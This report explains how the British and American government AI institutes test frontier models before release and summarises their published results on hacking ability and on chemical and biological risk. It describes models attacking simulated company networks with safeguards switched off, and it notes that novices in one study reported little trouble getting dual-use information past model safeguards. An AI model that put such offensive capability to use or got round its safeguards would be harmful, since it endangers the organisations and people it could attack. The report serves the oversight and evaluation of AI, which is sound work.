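# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release: What the UK and US Institutes Examine, What They Publish, and Why Developers Need Not Follow Their Advice

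## The two institutes and what a test before release is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, or close to it. A model that can help a programmer find a flaw in software can also help an intruder find it, and much the same is true of knowledge of chemistry and biology. The British and American governments have each set up a body that tests these models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Testing by an outside body before a developer releases a model is called pre-deployment testing.

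Both institutes focus mainly on whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers provide their models by agreement. Neither institute has the legal power to forbid or delay a release, so a test's influence depends on what the developer does with the results.

### Place in government, size and names

UK AISI started work in November 2023 and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke the department up. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Another official announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that the institute would sit under the Office for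 the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's office with the core of the Cabinet Office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) gave the same account and noted that other parts of AI policy went to the business and culture departments. In October 2026 the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

The AI Security Institute is well funded for a government research team. In mid-2026 it reported a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, which matters because running a large model through thousands of test questions takes a lot of computing power. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, includes an additional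 £120 million for the institute, but the Treasury did not state how many years the sum covers, so the annual increase is unclear.

The leadership has changed too. Jade Leung helped build the institute's research programme as chief technology officer. She gave up that full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

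CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST does not license products, and the centre's duties are consistent with that. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the main point of contact in the US government for companies that want their commercial systems tested. It makes "voluntary agreements" with them, leads unclassified tests for national-security risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and is responsible for resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome, a task with no equivalent in UK AISI's published mission.

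NIST gives neither a headcount nor a budget in that description. A headcount would understate how many people work on an American test, because evaluators from other agencies can join in. They do so partly through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across the government.

Both bodies have changed their names, and older documents carry the older ones.

| Body | Official name | Period |
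|---|---|---|
| British | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| British | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Since 14 February 2025 |
| American | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | Until June 2025 |
| American | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| American | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 |

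The US institute's newest name is part of a wider change in federal vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the government now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The "SI systems" in NIST's current description are therefore what are usually called AI systems. Nearly all the American tests on record date from before the change, and CAISI remains the more familiar name.

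### One test from start to finish

A test begins with an agreement, often made long before there is a particular model to examine. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and allow work in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match new instructions from the commerce secretary. UK AISI has arrangements with developers too, including a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates no legally enforceable duties.

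The British institute has disclosed more than its US counterpart about the next stage, preparation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in February 2025, describes how staff design the experiments, draft the report and have both reviewed before they start work with the model. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration. It saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to change the standards for judging results after seeing them. To keep the material secret, the institute assigns one code name to each main company and another to each pre-release test, and only staff on a named list have access.

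The developer then gives the institute access to the model, ideally in more than one version. UK AISI wants the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. American practice is similar. NIST reported that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, but it gave no figure. UK AISI also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators and for the company's internal results, so that it can check its own results against them. It seeks guarantees that the company will not log the test sessions, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them, even unintentionally.

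The tests themselves divide by domain. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI named four areas:

- misuse, meaning chemical, biological and cyber harms
- effects on society, such as the manipulation of people's beliefs
- the ability of a model to act on its own in ways that might limit human oversight
- the strength of safeguards

CAISI's brief is narrower. It concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither institute's list mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, the R and N in CBRN.

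The quickest tests within a domain are automated. Software marks the model's answers to sets of questions, or the model attempts practical tasks using tools. More elaborate hacking tasks take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers measure how well a model can carry out an attack. Specialists can also spend time questioning a model by hand, which covers fewer subjects in more depth. The slowest method is to study uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools alone. Researchers compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only an internet search. If two in ten people complete an exercise with a search engine and five in ten complete it with the model as well, the uplift is three in ten. The exercise has to be a harmless stand-in for the real task, and UK AISI acknowledges that such stand-ins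 need careful checking.

How many of these methods are used on a model depends on the time available. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first consists of light, automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If those tests turn up something concerning or surprising, a standard round follows, with manual work and some questioning by experts, and takes another one to two weeks. An elevated round, with full expert testing and possibly an uplift study, can last several weeks. The institute called the scheme a work in progress and an "ideal end state", and it may well have changed since. The institute acknowledged a weakness in the design, which is that nothing triggers the heavier tests if the light ones miss a problem. It did not say how often that might happen.

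After testing, the institute reports privately to the developer, before the release if possible. The findings are meant to be useful in practice. For instance, a developer might learn that a certain kind of attack defeats its safeguards, and repair them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes sharing findings with companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts as routine. The developer may not receive every finding, however. At the time of *Early lessons*, the institute was still working out how to share those that touch on national security.

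The company then decides whether and when to release the model. If it does, it commonly publishes a system card, which is its own report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, and which may mention what the government testers found. The institute may publish its own report or nothing. Some models are never released. In May 2026, NIST said that CAISI's completed evaluations included several of state-of-the-art models that the developers had not released. Outsiders have no public product to compare with those results.

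### How to read a result

A test can measure what a model is able to do or how well its safeguards keep people from using that ability. A model with its safeguards removed might give real help with a dangerous task, while the public version refuses nearly every such request. A headline that the model "can" do something dangerous would then be accurate about the ability but misleading about what an ordinary user will encounter. It is at least as serious a mistake to treat refusals as proof that the model lacks the ability, because someone who gets past them can use whatever ability the model has. The institutes therefore ask for versions without safeguards, and readers need to know which version the testers had before interpreting a result.

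Safeguards matter less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor or filter what people do with copies on their own machines, so the model's abilities matter most. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Only a test before release can help a developer fix a problem before the public meets it, but the test has to fit into the time the developer allows, and the model may still change afterwards. To gain time, UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final one, though it conceded that nobody had yet settled how similar a proxy must be. Tests after release have no such deadline, and they examine the product that people actually use. They also catch later changes, since the developer may connect the model to web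 search or other software, and outsiders may discover ways to get more out of it. A test before release covers only the model as it was at the time, so UK AISI would like to test at intervals over a model's whole life.

The institutes' findings are advice, and the institutes do not grant permission to release a model. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was "too nascent" for tests to certify that a system is safe. This scientific limit is separate from the legal one and would still apply if Parliament gave the institute a veto. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He urged restraint but left the companies to judge whether their control was adequate. So when a company states that a government institute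 tested its model, the statement establishes that a test took place, but not that the institute approved the release or was satisfied with what it saw.

### How many tests there have been

DSIT said in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026.

The British figure counts models and the American one counts evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, so the totals do not show that the Americans did more. Neither total separates tests before release from tests after it, so neither shows how many models the institutes tested before the public could use them. The totals also do not distinguish a few days of automated questions from several weeks of expert work.

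CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the May count. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. Neither announcement included a new total.

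## Published tests of hacking ability

Published results on hacking run from late 2024 to December 2026, and both the tests and the models changed over that period. The early tests consisted of short, separate puzzles, while the newest gives a model a whole simulated company network to attack and lets it work unaided for hours or days.

### Short challenges and the trend to 2025

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness, and the model must find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. Software can mark the attempt by checking whether the model returns the right text. UK AISI grades its challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years.

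Such challenges were the usual measure in 2024, when UK AISI and US AISI jointly tested two models. They published the first test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November and the second, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. UK AISI described both as pre-deployment evaluations, and both covered biology as well as hacking. The tests are now mostly of historical interest because the models of that time were weak at hacking by the standards of 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, so neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor o1 could.

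In December 2025, a year after the joint tests, UK AISI pooled its results so far in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 the best ones succeeded at half of them on average, and that year the institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. UK AISI wanted to show a trend, not to rank models or companies, so its trend lines combine many models, and readers cannot tell from them which tests took place before release and which after.

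The same publication measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Experts estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and UK AISI calculated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. UK AISI treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth could have been faster.

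In February 2026, the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Task length nearly triples in a year at the earlier rate and grows almost sixfold at the revised one. Two models tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond the revised trend too. It was unclear at the time whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

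Scores like these are safer to read as minimums, because they depend partly on the scaffold, the software that testers build around a model to give it tools and instructions. In one experiment for the *Trends Report*, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model. Its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model itself. With the improved scaffold, the model reached a 25% success rate using only about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) it had needed with the ordinary one. An attacker with enough time could make similar improvements.

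### From puzzles to networks

Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, but breaking into a company takes dozens of steps in a workable order, across many machines, and the attacker has to recover when a step fails. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) criticised the older challenges as unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The institute had started by adapting public challenges and was now building its own cyber ranges.

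A gain in reliability that hardly shows on single challenges can make a large difference to how often a model gets through a whole network, which helps to explain why the two kinds of test can give such different results. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has a 95% chance of success at each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95^32, or about 19%. With a 99% chance at each step, it is about 72%. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often retry one that fails, so these numbers do not describe any actual model.

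Models did poorly on ranges at first. The *Trends Report* gives results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. In early 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, was the institute's best-known test for much of the year. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test breaking in from outside.

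The Last Ones also has no active defenders. In a real company, people and software watch for intrusions and respond, perhaps by disconnecting a machine or closing an account. On the range, a model can set off every alarm and keep trying until something works. Success therefore shows that the model can get through such a network when nobody tries to stop it.

A range without defenders does not test evasion, the skill of escaping detection, and figures from Irregular, a private company that tests models, suggest that this is a serious omission. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older model, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, barely above the older model's 51%.

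### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its results the same month. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that the institute had early access to the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Anthropic regarded the model as too powerful for general release, so the tests are hard to classify as either pre-release or post-release.

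On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On The Last Ones, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. These figures imply that Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps in its seven unsuccessful attempts, so most of its lead came from the three complete runs.

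It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that represents operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI warned against taking this as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. Each attempt on the ranges was limited to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results.

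UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It also expected that test ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

According to Shah, UK AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had already become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. The website gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Its figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 73% that UK AISI published in April. Gaps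 of a few percentage points, or of one run in ten, are too small to rank the two models.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model for use on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. For an open-weight model, the download date matters more than the initial release date because a developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

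*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June, scored 24%.

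The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so a score of 32% does not mean that Kimi K3 fully solved a third of the tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In the second test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged step 28.5. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

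| Model | Results published | Complete runs | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | – | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models of July, but its average was slightly better than that of Opus 4.6, the runner-up in April. This roughly matches another finding UK AISI published in 2026, that recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

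The American models ran with their safeguards off, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do. They overstate the difference for an ordinary user, because the American models would have their safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards would restrict little.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. On the scale they used, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

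They also repeated the earlier warnings that The Last Ones has only about 20 machines, contains a deliberate route for the attacker, and has no active defences. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence of reliability. A model with a 10% chance of completing the range on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so a test of this size could easily have recorded no successes.

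### Zero Energy, December 2026

After Mythos Preview, UK AISI made its ranges harder, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The main change is that its designers did not plant a way in. Earlier ranges had a weak route for the model to discover, so the testers knew from the start that the task was possible. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and use an attack path in a network whose security design experts had already reviewed.

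The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gave the typical times and costs.

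| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November and ended on 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI published the system card four days later, on 17 November. GPT-5.6 Sol must have been tested after release, because it had been public since July, before the range could have been ready. It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra was tested before or after its release.

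GPT-6 Astra also made 12 attempts, but a fault in the testing infrastructure cut one short, so the institute counted 11. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, so 12 successes out of 12 do not establish that a model always succeeds. More importantly, all 23 successes took place on the same network. They are good evidence that the models can succeed repeatedly there, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed on networks with a different design.

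GPT-5.6 Sol's failures should also be interpreted cautiously. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted UK AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. It had scored 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, six points behind GPT-6 Astra, and a long attack can magnify a small difference like this.

**Time and cost.** Many headlines used the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The typical run took almost three times as long and cost $168, which is still very little for an attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. These figures cover only the use of the model, not a real attacker's other expenses.

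Thesis9 pointed out that people had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which is a different job from breaking in. Some reports had contrasted those five months with the five-hour attack. UK AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It had also overestimated how long the range would remain useful, and Henry de Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

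A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models still had no login details, but UK AISI accepted that they had in effect begun from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a protected network than about entering one from outside. The task was still not trivial, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time, apparently with the same advantage. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

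Zero Energy has automated security controls, which The Last Ones lacked, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice, keep its access or do real damage. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Fewer systems give an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is hard to know whether the small size helped or hindered the models.

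Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no internet access, and the institute did not try to draw out their best performance. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, an approach UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and said the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

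**The "Critical" rating.** OpenAI sorts the dangerous abilities of its models into levels under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is the highest. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". OpenAI recognises two routes to "Critical" in cybersecurity, and one is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
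- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

UK AISI concluded that its results support the rating for both Astra models, and the evidence is relevant to the second route. The models had only a broad goal, and the attack was new in the sense that nobody had prepared a path for it. It is harder to establish that they carried out the attack "from start to finish", because the setup error let them skip part of the beginning. A test on one simulated company also cannot show whether the models qualify by the first route, which concerns many real systems.

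Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." UK AISI had seen the same model defeat Zero Energy, a network that followed many standard defensive practices. The two findings are compatible if "fully hardened" is a higher standard than Zero Energy met. One reason to think it is higher is that Zero Energy had no security team.

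While that question was still open, Peter Haigh argued in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. UK AISI intends to run other companies' models on Zero Energy but has so far published results only for OpenAI's, so nobody can yet use the range to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

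## Published tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Published results mostly cover biology and chemistry, and almost nothing is public about how models perform on radiological and nuclear questions. UK AISI has published biology and chemistry results since 2024, with more detail on biology. The American institute published biology results for two models in 2024, and in October 2026 a company released a chemistry benchmark that the institute had helped develop.

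Even the biology results are harder to interpret than those on hacking. A cyber range lets a model carry out a whole attack in simulation, and software can check whether it worked. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a weapon, so testers use partial or harmless substitutes. They check whether a model knows the science, whether its advice would help in a laboratory, or whether people do better with the model than without it. A model might do very well on one of these tests and still make little difference to someone trying to cause harm. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports.

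### The results of 2024

UK AISI published its first substantial results in May 2024. It asked five models more than 600 private questions written by experts in chemistry and biology. Several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute did not name the models, so the results gave readers some sense of the state of the technology but no information about particular products.

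The reports on the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year did name the models. For biology, US AISI relied mainly on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human experts on most parts, and o1 generally performed about as well as the models it was compared with. Outsiders can repeat a test that uses public questions, but a developer may have trained its model on them. UK AISI's private questions largely avoid that problem, but nobody outside can check them.

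### Scores on sets of questions

By December 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. The questions cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experimental design and the output of scientific software. People with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience answered the same questions, and their average scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, are the expert baselines.

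UK AISI reported that models scored 40% below the biology experts in 2022, first overtook them at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 scored 60% above them at best. These percentages are relative to the experts' baseline score of 38%, which implies that the models' scores rose from about 23% to about 61%. The institute said that performance in chemistry was catching up quickly but gave no figure in the text.

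The size of the lead also depends on who the experts were. The institute counted some professionals without a doctorate as equivalent to those with one, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know a great deal about biological risk but have little recent laboratory practice. Models also have an advantage over any individual when the questions cover many specialities, because few people are expert in all of them.

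The newest public chemistry results come from DualChem, Scale AI's benchmark of "dual-use" chemistry knowledge, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected DualChem's 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%, but this isn't comparable to UK AISI's 48% for human chemists because the questions are different.

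DualChem also compares models' ratings of how serious each question was with experts' ratings, and the two often differed. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use, which is not necessarily a failure, since many such questions have legitimate uses. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones, but Scale found no such relationship.

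The American government helped design the benchmark but did not run it. Scale and the institute signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale executive Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. CAISI and other government specialists then helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). The scores are Scale's, but Fenkell left it to the government to analyse them and decide what to do. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train on it.

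The AI Security Institute has explained that it uses question sets, even though their results are difficult to interpret, because specialists write them once and testers can then run them quickly on each new model with little extra work. Experiments with people address the more natural question of whether a model can help someone with a scientific task, but they are slow, expensive and hard to run on a large scale.

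CAISI has begun to standardise this kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a first draft of guidance for language models and AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps). NIST acknowledged that consistent ways of making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge".

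### Help with laboratory work

UK AISI tests whether models can write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, because knowing facts about biology is different from being able to get an experiment to work. A language model scores each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure could not work. UK AISI does not publish the details of high-risk tasks or the models' answers to them.

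Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. Staff then tested a selection in a real laboratory, which gives the scores some support independent of the marking system. These tests do not establish that every high-scoring protocol would work, and a written plan does not show whether a beginner could follow it. The time saved is clearer, as the institute estimated that a human expert needs several hours to write such a protocol, whereas a model takes seconds.

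UK AISI has a separate set of questions on troubleshooting failed experiments. A model first outperformed human experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could do so. The best models scored almost 90% above the expert baseline of 44%, or about 83%. On questions that include photographs, models trailed the experts until mid-2025, when UK AISI first saw one do better.

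| UK AISI test | Expert baseline | When a model first beat it | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | – | – |
| Biology troubleshooting, text | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 83% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting, text | 38% | – | – |
| Troubleshooting with images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |

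The percentages for the best models are converted from the relative scores that UK AISI published. Language models marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute was still working out how to check their marking. If they give higher marks to fluent, complete-looking text, they may overrate a model's answers relative to those of a hurried human expert.

Models did worse when the work required several connected steps. On one computer-based design task, models with research tools could find the information they needed from only general instructions, but they struggled to put it together correctly from start to finish. The institute still thought AI help might cut this kind of work from weeks to days. The test dates from 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then.

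UK AISI also reported that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and promised to publish more. This correlation is weak evidence that the model helped, because keen participants may ask more questions and work harder, and people who get further through a task have more occasions to ask.

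### Comparing people with and without a model

An uplift study can deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to its two groups. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in talent and motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model.

UK AISI had people without a scientific background write a laboratory protocol, some with the help of a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the model group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The practical importance of the ratio depends heavily on how well people do without a model. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply a success rate of about 54% in the model group, but if only 2% had,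 it would imply about 9%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from outside government, found a similarly large effect on computer-based tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outperformed experts limited to the internet on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

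Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. An uplift study of beginners can therefore understate what a more skilled user would gain. Among the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. These self-reports do not establish that the information was correct or would have been useful for a weapon.

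Results from real laboratories are less dramatic. Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, ran a small pilot study comparing people who had an AI reasoning model with people who had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that an untrained person often lacks practical skill more than knowledge. The researchers stressed that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

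The research organisation Active Site conducted a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with frontier models whose safety filters were off and some with only the internet. About 5.2% of the model group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. The trial found no significant effect from using the models in either direction.

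Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concluded with some confidence that there had been no large effect, which surprised many experts. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the model group to finish. If that had been the true rate, a result as low as the observed 5.2% would have been extremely unlikely. A smaller benefit is harder to exclude, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would more often than not fail to detect a doubling of the success rate. People with models needed fewer attempts at some tasks and completed some earlier, which hints at such a benefit.

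In a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. These findings weaken one possible explanation for the trial's result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and written advice conveys badly. If that were the reason, better models might not help much. The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it would be risky to assume that a repeat with current models would find the same.

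The gap between computer tasks and laboratory work also affects how to read the institutes' own results, because nearly all of UK AISI's published numbers on biology come from written questions and plans, where the measured gains are largest.

### What counts as a good uplift study

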